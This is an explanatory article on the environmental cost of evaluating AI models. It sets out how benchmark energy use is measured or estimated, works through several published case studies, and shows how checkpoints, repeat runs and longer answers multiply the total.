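# The Environmental Cost of Evaluating AI Models and the Case for Smaller, More Efficient Benchmarks

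## What happens in an evaluation run and where the energy goes

People who build or study AI models test them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Each item is one question or task, such as a multiple-choice question about medicine or a programming exercise. A run is one pass of one model, in one configuration, through the chosen items. The configuration is whatever an evaluator can vary without changing the model itself, such as the wording of the prompt or the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers.

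Every run uses electricity, though often not much. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) reports 0.181 kilowatt-hours for a 53-minute run of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, on a model with seven billion parameters. A 10-watt light bulb uses that much in about 18 hours. This energy use matters because evaluators seldom stop at one run, and because models now write much longer answers than they used to.

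### One item, from prompt to score

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often part of a word. For each item, the evaluation software assembles a prompt (instructions, question, answer options) and sends it to the model, which runs on one or more graphics processing units (GPUs). The model then works in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens at once and caches intermediate results. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the cache and the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training). *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that prefill draws high power for a short time because the GPU's arithmetic units are all busy. Decode draws less power for much longer because the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights and cached results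 from memory.

For short prompts, decode accounts for nearly all the energy. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured energy use on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. When they fixed the answer at 256 tokens and lengthened the prompt from 16 tokens to 2,048, the energy stayed at about 440 joules, give or take 2%. (A joule is one watt for one second.) When they fixed the prompt and lengthened the answer, each extra answer token added about 1.72 joules. Energy also rose almost in proportion to model size, across models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These figures exclude the power that the GPU draws when idle, so a meter at the wall would show more.

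The rule is weaker for long prompts. *Towards Green AI* (2026), a study of ten models on software tasks, also found that decode generally dominates, but longer inputs increased the energy used in both phases. The last tokens of an answer took up to 20% more energy than the first. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026), which used inputs of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens, argues that prefill deserves more attention than it gets. Prefill matters for benchmarks whose items include a whole code repository or a long report. For exam-style questions, counting output tokens is probably enough to estimate energy use.

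The evaluator then scores the model's answers. If an item has one right answer, a short program checks for a match, which uses negligible energy. For open-ended answers, evaluators commonly have a second model do the grading with a rubric. *QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark study of bias in compressed models, uses both methods, with exact matching for its 150 multiple-choice items from BBQ and a rubric for 480 open-ended ones. A judge model adds its own prefill and decode to every item it grades, and it can be bigger than the model under test. PaperBench, for example, asks AI agents (models that work through a task in steps, using tools) to replicate 20 research papers. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one agent's attempts at all 20 cost about $8,000 in model usage. Grading them costs $1,320 with a small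 judge model and would cost about $16,600 with a larger one, roughly twice as much as the attempts themselves.

### Who runs evaluations, and when

Developers run most of the early evaluations. During training they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test them to see whether training is going well and which copy to keep. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) used the French lab Kyutai's logs for its speech model Moshi. Periodic evaluation took 7.2% of the compute in the training runs analysed, and about a quarter of that went on generating samples for people to listen to. Lighter checks against held-out data took another 2.8%.

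One test of a checkpoint can be quick. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that one took 0.78 hours for the base version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Tests take more compute in the later stages of training, once the model has learned to reason at length before it answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, cites those long answers as one reason checkpoint evaluation takes a larger share of compute after the initial training.

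Before a release, the developer runs a final set of benchmarks for the announcement. Leaderboard operators then put many models through the same tests to rank them. Academics run benchmarks for their papers, usually on much smaller budgets. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports spending about $180 to run its models on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. Auditors, government institutes and journalists later repeat some of these evaluations, often because they cannot get the earlier results in enough detail to use them.

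### The cost identity

All of this reduces to one multiplication:

**Energy = models or checkpoints × configurations × items × repeat runs × tokens per item × energy per token × PUE**

**Emissions = energy × carbon intensity**

Evaluators repeat runs because a model can answer the same item differently from one run to the next. Averaging over several runs reduces the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a measured score. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 20% to the computers' energy use. Carbon intensity is the number of grams of CO2-equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

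The identity uses averages and omits some detail. "Tokens per item" counts only output tokens, so the energy per token has to include the energy used to read the prompt. If a judge model scores the answers, its tokens have to be counted separately. Energy per token should also cover the whole server, so a measurement of the GPU alone has to be scaled up.

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 items, and a model answers each in 500 tokens at 2 joules per token, a little above what Wang and colleagues measured. One run uses 1,000 × 500 × 2 = 1,000,000 joules. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so this is about 0.28 kilowatt-hours before overhead. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives an overhead factor (PUE) of 1.2 and a grid carbon intensity of 332 grams per kilowatt-hour for the Texas data centre where the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3. With those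 values, one run uses 0.33 kilowatt-hours and emits about 111 grams of CO2-equivalent.

| What the evaluator does | Energy before overhead | Energy with PUE 1.2 | Emissions at 332 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.28 kWh | 0.33 kWh | 0.11 kg |
| Ten repeat runs | 2.8 kWh | 3.3 kWh | 1.1 kg |
| Ten repeat runs on each of 100 checkpoints | 278 kWh | 333 kWh | 111 kg |
| The same, with answers of 10,000 tokens | 5,560 kWh | 6,670 kWh | 2,210 kg |

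The last row is plausible. The reasoning versions of Olmo 3 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average during one stage of their training, and the answers in *Reasoning Shift* typically ran from 5,000 to 30,000. Each step in the table looks modest to the person who decides on it, but the last row is 20,000 times the first. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them also halves the total.

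### Who controls which factor

The evaluator decides how many checkpoints, configurations, items and repeat runs to include, and can partly control the length of the answers by capping output or setting a rule for when to stop. In *Towards Green AI*, three of the ten models kept generating unnecessary text after they had finished the task, and stopping them cut energy use by up to 89%. But a cap can also cut off a model that is still working towards the right answer.

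PUE and carbon intensity depend on who operates the data centre. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) used a PUE of 1.12 and a carbon intensity of 350 grams per kilowatt-hour for Microsoft's cloud, 1.14 and 287 for Amazon's, and 1.27 and 600 for DeepSeek's data centres in China. The highest PUE is about 13% above the lowest, while the highest carbon intensity is about twice the lowest. National grids differ even more: López-Rauhut and colleagues used 35 grams per kilowatt-hour for Sweden and 612 for Poland, so the same run would emit about 17 times as much in Poland. An evaluator who rents computers can sometimes choose the region, and on these figures that choice can affect emissions more than any plausible improvement in PUE.

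Energy per token depends on the model, the GPU, and software settings such as the batch size, which is the number of items the GPU processes at once. Someone who runs an open model on a rented server can set most of these, but someone who pays a company for access to its model over the internet can't set any of them and usually can't find out what they are.

### Electricity, carbon, water and hardware

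GPUs use the largest share of a server's electricity, "over 60%" in the measurements of *TokenPowerBench* (2025), and processors, memory and fans use the rest. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers a whole production system and puts the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours. AI chips used 58% of that, ordinary processors and memory 25%, standby machines 10%, and data-centre overhead 8%. Counting only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, reduced the figure to 0.10 watt-hours. An evaluation differs from a chat service in several ways, including having less need for standby machines, but its energy figure also depends on what is counted, and that choice can more than double the result.

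Carbon emissions figures also depend on the accounting method, so figures that use different methods are not comparable, even for the same electricity. Location-based figures use the emissions of the grid that supplies the data centre, while market-based figures give a company credit for the clean energy it buys. For 2024, the carbon intensity of Google's electricity was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour by the location-based method and 94 by the market-based method.

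Water consumption does not always track carbon emissions. Data centres may evaporate water for cooling, and so do power stations. For Moshi, power stations accounted for nearly all of an estimated 19 million litres. Olmo 3's data centre has a closed cooling loop, so Morrison and colleagues counted no cooling water on site. They counted 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour at the power stations. Google's published figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt covers only the data centre's water. Low-carbon grids can consume a lot of water, because hydroelectric and nuclear plants do. López-Rauhut and colleagues estimate that developing Moshi in Sweden instead of Poland would have cut electricity emissions from 3,200 tonnes to 183 but raised water consumption from 7 million litres to 27 million.

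The operational footprint consists of electricity use and the carbon and water that come with it. Manufacturing the chips and servers adds an embodied footprint, which researchers usually spread over the hardware's working life and assign to each job by the hours it uses. For Olmo 3, this came to 172 of 4,251 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, about 4%. For Moshi, it was about a third of 319 tonnes. Part of the gap comes from France's clean electricity, which makes Moshi's total smaller and manufacturing's share of it larger. The rest comes from what each team counted. For Moshi, López-Rauhut and colleagues included memory, power supplies and the rest of the server, while for Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues used a rough estimate per GPU because manufacturers do not publish the data. Skipping an evaluation run saves electricity immediately, but the chips already exist, so it reduces manufacturing emissions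 only if lower demand eventually leads someone to buy fewer of them.

### Dollars, GPU-hours and kilowatt-hours

Few evaluation reports give energy use, and more often they give GPU-hours or money. A GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour, so a run on eight GPUs for ten hours takes 80 GPU-hours. GPU-hours are a poor measure of how hard the hardware worked. In one stage of training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, one group of GPUs generated answers while another updated the model. Both groups logged the same number of GPU-hours, but the first used 3,575 kilowatt-hours and the second 768, because the second spent much of its time waiting. GPU-hours are even harder to compare across different chips.

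Price is an even less direct measure of energy use. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* prices an hour on an Nvidia H100 at $2.50, and *Olmo 3* prices it at $2. An H100 drawing 600 watts accounts for about 1.25 kilowatt-hours per hour when overhead for the rest of the server and the building is included, based on Morrison and colleagues' factors. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 13 cents, around a twentieth of the rental price. Prices per token also vary for other reasons, including competition and the seller's margin. Among the models in *Reasoning Shift*, a million output tokens cost from $0.18 to $3.00, so the invented benchmark's 500,000 output tokens would cost between 9 cents and $1.50. That 17-fold difference in price does not mean that the more expensive run used 17 times the electricity.

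## Measuring the energy of one benchmark run

Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can read its energy use from the hardware. Those who pay for access through an API have to estimate it, because the model runs on the provider's servers. Papers report both measurements and estimates in kilowatt-hours, but an estimate can be several times too high or too low.

### Reading the hardware

Nvidia's GPUs come with a software interface, the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), that reports the GPU's current power draw and, on most data-centre GPUs, the total energy used since the driver loaded. The evaluator loads the AI model, notes the total, runs all the benchmark items and subtracts the first total from the new one. If the difference is 720,000 joules, the GPU used 0.2 kilowatt-hours. A run on eight GPUs requires a separate measurement for each.

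CodeCarbon, an open-source Python package, automates this and covers more of the machine. It reads the energy use of the GPU through NVML and of the processor and memory through RAPL, a similar Intel interface, then multiplies the total by the carbon intensity of the local grid to estimate emissions. It can miss short changes in power because it samples at intervals. Sensors inside a server also don't measure the building's cooling, so the evaluator still has to apply a PUE.

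The energy used by a whole benchmark run is easier to measure than the energy used by a single answer. Servers process many prompts at once, so *From Prompts to Power* (2025) has to divide each batch's energy among prompts of different lengths to get a figure for each one. An evaluator who needs only the total can skip that step, as long as nobody else is using the GPU. Measured totals are often small. For example, the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, recorded roughly 0.2 to 0.75 kilowatt-hours for runs of 2,000 items.

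An energy measurement is only valid for the set-up that produced it. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites work at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Michigan in which the measured joules per token for the same model on the same GPU varied several-fold depending on the batch size, the answer length or even the measuring instrument.

### Estimating from outside

The most common tool for API models is EcoLogits, another open-source Python package. It estimates the footprint of a request by adding up the contributions of the parts of the service that handle it (Rincé and Banse, 2025). It takes the number of output tokens from the provider's response and looks up the model's total and active parameter counts, since many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. The total count determines how many GPUs the model needs, and the active count largely determines the computation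 per token. EcoLogits converts these counts into energy per token using measurements of open models on known hardware. It then adds the energy used by the rest of the server and by cooling, and a share of the emissions from making the equipment.

Rincé and Banse describe the sizes for closed models as "educated guesses". GenAI Impact, the non-profit behind the package, publishes its guesses in a spreadsheet, *Supplemental material*, with a warning that the data might not be accurate.

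Jegham and colleagues estimate energy from response time instead of model size. They calculate how long an answer takes from the delay before the first token and the model's speed in tokens per second, both of which outsiders can observe. They then multiply that time by the power of the server they think the provider uses and by the provider's power usage effectiveness (PUE).

Suppose a large model starts to answer after half a second and writes 100 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token response takes 10.5 seconds. Jegham and colleagues assume a server with eight H100-class GPUs and a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts, partly loaded and shared by eight requests. Each request then accounts for roughly 0.65 kilowatts, or about 2.1 watt-hours over 10.5 seconds with a PUE of 1.12. At the same load, the estimate would halve if sixteen requests shared the server and double if four did, and an outsider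 can't see how many do.

The method's estimates are close to the few figures that companies have published. It gives 0.42 watt-hours for a short GPT-4o query, compared with the 0.34 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stated for an average ChatGPT query, and it comes within 5% of the French company Mistral's published carbon figure for one of its models. This is mild support, because Altman didn't give a method or a query length. One weakness is that the formula counts all waiting time as energy use. For a long prompt, it gives DeepSeek-R1 29.1 watt-hours on DeepSeek's own servers and 7.4 on Microsoft's. Older or less efficient equipment may explain some of the difference, but so could a queue of users, and a request uses very little electricity while it waits.

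Evaluators can measure the length of answers from the token counts the API reports, while people who estimate a chatbot's footprint have to assume it. That assumption is the main reason Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gives for disagreeing with a widely cited figure of three watt-hours per query.

### A worked estimate: ProMoral-Bench

Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, compared ten ways of prompting a model on moral judgements and on refusing harmful requests. They ran four commercial models through APIs, for 77,653 evaluations in all, and published the whole energy calculation:

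1. Their logs showed 96.6 million tokens.
2. They multiplied by 1.5 for preliminary tuning, retries and answers that their software could not parse, which gave about 145 million.
3. At 2.5 joules per token, that is 362.5 million joules, or about 100 kilowatt-hours.
4. A PUE of 1.15 raised it to 115 kilowatt-hours.
5. At 0.35 to 0.45 kilograms of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, emissions came to between 40 and 52 kilograms, which they reported as 40–55.

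Only the first of these numbers comes directly from a log. The table varies one assumption at a time, with carbon intensity at the midpoint of 0.40 unless a row lists a different value.

| Assumption changed | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 kWh | 46 kg |
| No allowance for tuning and retries | 77 kWh | 31 kg |
| Half the tokens are prompt tokens and cost almost nothing | 58 kWh | 23 kg |
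| 5 joules per token | 231 kWh | 93 kg |
| 12.5 joules per token | 579 kWh | 231 kg |
| PUE of 1.27 | 128 kWh | 51 kg |
| Swedish grid (0.035 kg/kWh) | 116 kWh | 4 kg |
| Polish grid (0.612 kg/kWh) | 116 kWh | 71 kg |

Both of the higher joule figures come from Jegham and colleagues' results for medium-length prompts, excluding overhead and spreading the energy over both the prompt and the answer. Their results imply about 5 joules for GPT-4.1, one of the four models in ProMoral-Bench. The 12.5-joule figure is for DeepSeek-V3 on DeepSeek's own servers, a model closely related to another of the four.

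The row on prompt tokens is hypothetical, but it is motivated by an estimate from Thomas and colleagues, who put a plain prompt at 0.37 watt-hours per query and the same prompt with five worked examples at 0.98. Five examples make the prompt much longer without necessarily lengthening the answer, so the calculation appears to apply the full per-token energy rate to prompt tokens. For short prompts, however, Wang and colleagues found that extra prompt tokens added almost no energy use.

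The published range of 40–55 kilograms is therefore much too narrow. It reflects only uncertainty about the electricity grid, while the energy per token alone could plausibly multiply the result by five. PUE, which papers tend to quote to two decimal places, has little effect by comparison.

### Checking estimates against measurements

Few studies have both estimated and measured the energy use of the same runs. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) did both. This benchmark from the German state-owned printing company Bundesdruckerei compares 39 models for the country's public sector. It used EcoLogits to estimate energy use and checked the estimates against CodeCarbon measurements on 31 runs of four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

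In the median run, the measured energy was 0.9 times the estimate. Part of the gap may arise because EcoLogits includes cooling, which CodeCarbon's sensors don't measure. Individual runs ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 times the estimate, and Dalerci and colleagues identified two main causes.

The first was hardware. Their version of EcoLogits assumed A100-class GPUs, and on real A100s the median ratio was 1.03. It was 0.63 on the T4, a smaller GPU with a maximum draw of 70 watts, compared with 300 for the A100.

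The second was long prompts. EcoLogits estimates energy from output tokens alone. Pathania, Mehra and colleagues (2026) object in *SEALing the Gap* that it would therefore give the same estimate for 100 input tokens as for 100 billion. In *MÖVE*, the three worst underestimates, by factors of 1.9 to 9.1, were all for a task in which models read documents of about 19,000 words and replied with about 42 tokens. When models wrote summaries of the same documents, the estimates were close to the measurements.

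EcoLogits thus gives reasonable estimates for ordinary questions and answers on models of moderate size, but poor ones when the input is much longer than the output. Dalerci and colleagues acknowledge that thirty-one runs are too few to derive a correction factor, and the check didn't include models close in size to today's largest.

Pathania and colleagues at Accenture are working on an alternative that covers both prompt and answer. They trained a statistical model on published energy measurements, with inputs such as token counts, model size and response times. Its average error was 5–7% for models within the range of sizes it was trained on, which ended at 111 billion parameters, and 25–32% beyond that range. In a test against outside measurements of two small Llama models, its estimates were 17% and 22% too high. If errors of this size are typical, they would clearly improve on the spread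 in *MÖVE*.

Dalerci and colleagues estimate that the full benchmark, which sent 601,618 queries to 39 models, used 1,564 kilowatt-hours of electricity. That is more than 13 times the figure for ProMoral-Bench, but emissions were less than twice as high, at about 75 kilograms, because the servers were in Sweden. The three models that used the most electricity accounted for 48% of the total.

### The Vals estimate: a month of household electricity

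In September 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI applied EcoLogits to much larger models and longer tasks. *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026) uses token counts from the Vals Index, a set of 2,157 tasks in fields such as finance, coding, healthcare and law that models work through as agents. The report covers only open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, because EcoLogits requires a model's size.

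Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, led the open-weight models with a score of 57%. Running it through the index once would use about as much electricity as an average US home uses in a month. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored four points lower and used roughly a twentieth of the energy per task.

Fowler and colleagues give most of their totals as everyday comparisons, which can be converted back into kilowatt-hours. Jegham and colleagues estimate that 35,000 US homes use 377,685 megawatt-hours a year, or about 900 kilowatt-hours per home per month. The Vals report itself counts 21.2 kilowatt-hours as a day's use, or 636 for a 30-day month. It also compares the average Kimi K3 task to charging a laptop twenty times and, for water, to flushing a toilet. The last two rows below assume a 60-watt-hour laptop battery, a six-litre flush, and the report's ratio of about 4.3 litres per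 kilowatt-hour.

| Comparison for Kimi K3 | Energy per task | Energy for 2,157 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A month of home electricity, at 21.2 kWh a day | 0.29 kWh | 636 kWh |
| A month of home electricity, from Jegham and colleagues' figures | 0.42 kWh | 900 kWh |
| Twenty laptop charges per task | 1.2 kWh | 2,600 kWh |
| One toilet flush per task | 1.4 kWh | 3,000 kWh |

The comparisons for a single task are roughly three to five times higher than those for the whole index. This may be because the "average task" gives each field equal weight, so a field with a few very long tasks would raise the average without adding much to the total. Either way, the headline figure is best read as several hundred kilowatt-hours, possibly a few thousand.

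The underlying assumptions add more uncertainty and could make the Vals figure too low or too high. The estimate leaves out input tokens, cached text and prefill, which would make it too low because agents reread long histories at every step. *MÖVE* showed that EcoLogits is least accurate when the input is long. The figure could be too high because the study assumes H100 GPUs and 16-bit model weights, whereas providers often use newer chips and compress weights to fewer bits. IntuitionLabs also reports a 2026 Microsoft Research analysis that found widely cited per-query figures were four to twenty times too high for well-optimised commercial services.

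The report also estimates that Kimi K3 used 169.5 watt-hours to write 6,400 tokens in one sample conversation. That is about 95 joules per token, more than thirty times the figure in ProMoral-Bench. Some difference is expected, because Kimi K3 is a very large model and EcoLogits attributes all the energy to output tokens. But the two results still differ greatly, even though both teams followed a documented method.

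Neuralwatt's *Reviewing K3, DSv4F, and GLM5.2 Models for Real-world Energy Impact* provides a rough check, using 24 hours of readings from the company's own servers running a live service. Per output token, Kimi K3 used about 19 times as much energy as DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the Vals conversation implies about 17 times. The two sources agree less well on GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 used 3.6 times as much energy per token as GLM-5.2 on Neuralwatt's servers and 6.5 times as much in the Vals estimate. Neuralwatt runs the models on different hardware and doesn't present this as a controlled comparison, but the results suggest that the Vals ranking is sound, though they don't show whether its absolute figures are accurate.

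For closed models, Fowler and colleagues offer only a calculator that estimates energy use from assumed specifications. For example, a model with six trillion parameters that used 30% of them for each token would take 21.2 kilowatt-hours to complete a single task. No one outside the companies that develop closed models can tell whether any real model fits that description.

### Why price is a poor substitute

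Every API user gets a bill, but the amount can be a poor guide to energy use. Fowler and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro is nearly 15 times cheaper than Kimi K3 per output token and about six times cheaper per task, yet its estimated footprint is roughly the same. An evaluator who switched from Kimi K3 to DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated energy from the bill would report a saving of more than 80%, even though energy use had barely changed.

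This is partly because cheaper models can need more tokens to finish a task, which would also explain why the price gap is narrower per task than per token. Providers also discount tokens to win customers. The energy figures are estimates, but both models were assessed with the same tool and assumptions, and the errors would have to differ greatly between the models for the energy gap to match the price gap.

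Electricity is a small part of the bill, as it is with rented GPUs. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, it accounts for about $12 of the estimated $800 to $1,200 that Thomas and colleagues spent on ProMoral-Bench.

### An early attempt at scale: the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing site, attached a carbon figure to each model on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that it has since retired. Hugging Face's *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance* (2025) reviews more than 3,000 evaluations since June 2024 and analyses 2,742 of the models.

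Hugging Face estimated the energy used by each evaluation from its runtime. According to its documentation, *C02 calculation*, the software multiplied the runtime by 5.6 kilowatts (eight H100 GPUs at their maximum of 700 watts each) and then by 269.8 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the average for electricity in Virginia. One hour therefore counted as 1.5 kilograms of CO2. This overestimates emissions from the GPUs, which rarely run at full power throughout, but leaves out emissions from CPUs, memory and cooling. Nobody has published measurements that would show which error is larger.

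Hugging Face gives no grand total, but it reports that evaluating the best community-made models with fewer than 10 billion parameters emitted less than 5 kilograms of CO₂ each, which by the formula is up to 3.3 hours and 18.5 kilowatt-hours. Because every model ran on the same hardware with the same software, comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. Official fine-tuned versions of two models with around 70 billion parameters took twice as much energy as the base versions. By contrast, the base model Qwen2-72B used far more energy than the models fine-tuned from it, probably because one of the benchmarks had no rule for when to stop, so a model that didn't end its own answer could keep generating text until it hit the limit of 1,280 tokens.

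### What usually falls outside the boundary

Energy measurements can easily leave out judge models. The 1,564 kilowatt-hours in *MÖVE* cover running the 39 models under test, but not GPT-4o Mini, which graded many of the answers. ProMoral-Bench used a separate model, Cohere's Command A, to help judge 8,559 responses, and its published calculation doesn't include that model. The omission may not matter much when the answers are short and the judge is small, but as the PaperBench grading costs show, a judge can use more than the model it grades.

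Some estimates also leave out failed and preliminary runs. Thomas and colleagues rightly include them, though their round figure of 1.5 looks like a rough estimate. The Vals total is extrapolated from average token counts and assumes a single run without failures. The Open LLM Leaderboard took runtimes from results files, so it would have missed any evaluation that crashed before writing one.

The energy used by idle hardware is harder to assign to a benchmark run. Jegham and colleagues leave out unused GPUs in a partly loaded server because they can't know whether other customers are using them. Hugging Face ran its evaluations on GPUs that were idling between other jobs. Those GPUs would have drawn some power anyway, so the evaluations added less electricity use than the formula attributed to them. If a lab keeps GPUs running mainly so that evaluations can start at once, the energy used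 while waiting belongs in the evaluation's footprint, but measurements that start with the first prompt will miss it.

The ProMoral-Bench and leaderboard figures don't include hardware manufacturing, and Jegham and colleagues deliberately exclude it. EcoLogits includes raw material mining, hardware production and transport, so its carbon figures aren't directly comparable with theirs. It leaves out model training and the disposal of old equipment, for which Rincé and Banse found too little data.

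## How repeated evaluation adds up

Published records from real projects show how large the multipliers in the cost identity can get and roughly how much of a model's total footprint comes from evaluation.

### Checkpoints

The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia models so that others could study how language models change during training. It released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, or 2,464 in all. A researcher who wants to follow one skill through the whole collection has to run the same benchmark 2,464 times. Testing one Olmo 3 checkpoint took 0.78 hours. At that rate, running the Pythia tests one after another would take 80 days.

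*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* quotes a remark by Perlitz and colleagues, prompted by Pythia, that evaluation costs "may even surpass those of pretraining when evaluating checkpoints". Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The remark describes a possibility, not a measurement, and a rough calculation shows how much testing it would require. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it in a test, because training also involves working backwards through the model's calculations to adjust its weights. Suppose a model trains on 300 billion tokens and leaves 154 checkpoints. Testing would use as much computation as training only if each checkpoint were tested on about 5.8 billion tokens. A large suite of 100,000 items at 1,000 tokens each has 0.1 billion tokens, less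 than 2% of that amount.

The gap is narrower in practice because tests tend to use GPUs less efficiently than training does. It can close when training is very short, because the benchmark stays the same size however small the model is. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data from different sources, trained more than 7,000 small trial models. The smallest took 0.2 GPU-hours each, so any test longer than 12 GPU-minutes would have used more GPU time than the training. The training listed in the paper took about 32,000 GPU-hours, and the total with evaluation is about 34,000, which leaves around 7% for evaluation. If the small models accounted for most of that 7%, each took about 0.3 GPU-hours to test. Evaluation therefore used a small share of the project's GPU time, but probably more than training did for the smallest models.

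Developers also test many models they never release. Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, from a textbook on the later stages of training, reports that the team behind Tülu 3, an open training recipe, ran "on the order of thousands" of experiments and evaluations on models with seven billion parameters before settling on a final one. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3*, the team trained four versions in parallel for 36 hours to find the best learning rate. It then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints, a quarter of the time for that stage. The report doesn't give the number of GPUs in use during those 12 hours, so their share of the stage's energy could be much smaller.

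### More benchmarks and more models

Stanford researchers released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in 2022 to compare models on the same broad set of tests. It covered 30 models and 42 scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising text. Evaluating a model through an API cost between $85, for OpenAI's code-cushman-001, and $10,926, for AI21's 178-billion-parameter J1-Jumbo. Open models took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours each, and the two largest, BLOOM and OPT, took the most. The total came to roughly $100,000.

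At 300 watts per GPU, a plausible figure for the data-centre hardware of the time, 4,200 GPU-hours use 1,260 kilowatt-hours. The overhead factors from Morrison and colleagues, 1.74 for the rest of the server and 1.2 for the building, raise this to about 2,600 kilowatt-hours, or three to four months of electricity for a US home. The same calculation gives about 340 kilowatt-hours for the open model that needed the fewest GPU-hours. If the GPUs were idle much of the time, these figures are too high.

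HELM is now mainly of historical interest, and researchers have since used its results to test evaluation methods that need less computation. But evaluators still run many models on many benchmarks. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert says that AI labs work to improve their scores on about 50 priority benchmarks and publish only some of the results. Even choosing the benchmarks can require a lot of testing. To decide which tasks to group together in its own suite, the Olmo 3 team collected 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 models built by other organisations.

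### Longer answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes its testing costs. It has spent much more per model on testing reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a 2025 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on testing 12 reasoning models and about $2,400 on more than 80 others. That is around $430 per reasoning model and $30 for each of the rest.

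| Test | Model | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven benchmarks, 2025 | GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 5.5 million | $109 |
| Seven benchmarks, 2025 | o1 | 44 million | $2,767 |
| Ten benchmarks, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 million | $2,486 |
| Ten benchmarks, February 2026 | GPT-5.2, maximum reasoning | 130 million | $2,304 |
| Average task, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 27,000 | $3.26 |
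| Average task, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 78,000 | $7.63 |

OpenAI's o1 wrote eight times as many tokens as GPT-4o but cost 25 times as much to test, because OpenAI also charged more per token.

The February figures come from The Decoder, a technology news site. GPT-5.2 generated more than twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6, but its bill was slightly smaller. Generating 130 million tokens would take about 90 kilowatt-hours at 2.5 joules per token, the rate Thomas and colleagues assumed for ProMoral-Bench, and about 3,400 kilowatt-hours at the 95 joules per token that the Vals estimate implies for Kimi K3. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.2's energy use per token, so we don't know where in this range it falls.

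In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its main suite, the Intelligence Index, to give more weight to long tasks for agents. It dropped one benchmark because the best models no longer differed enough on it, and raised the limit on another from 100 turns to 250. It also began to publish each model's average cost, time and output tokens per task. Average costs ranged from $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $3.25 for Claude Fable 5, and leading models spent an average of 1.5 to 13.5 minutes per task generating text.

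In the September figures, also from Artificial Analysis (2026), output tokens no longer account for most of the bill. GPT-6 Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens, so 27,000 tokens account for $1.35 of the $3.26. Most of the remaining $1.91 presumably paid for input, which energy estimates based on output tokens omit. At OpenAI's prices, $1.91 buys about 150,000 input tokens if the model processes them all afresh and stores the results, or about 1.9 million if it reuses stored results for all of them.

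Newer models don't always write more. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same score on the index, but Astra uses about a third as many output tokens. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, scores slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and costs about 17% less per task. The suite also changes between versions, so these figures can't show how fast tokens per item are growing. The clearest evidence is still the comparison between o1 and GPT-4o, which answered the same questions.

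### Configurations

Scores depend on how evaluators run the test as well as on the model. Lambert reports that a prompt in the wrong format can reduce a score from 60% to almost zero, and that GPT-5.2 gained between 6 and 15 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line tasks, when evaluators allowed three to five times as long. To check whether a result depends on such choices, an evaluator has to try several, and each combination requires another run. For example, testing every combination of five prompt formats, three levels of reasoning effort and two time limits takes 30 runs.

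Running each question several times multiplies the total again. The Olmo 3 team averaged its scores over 32 attempts per question on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and over 10 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

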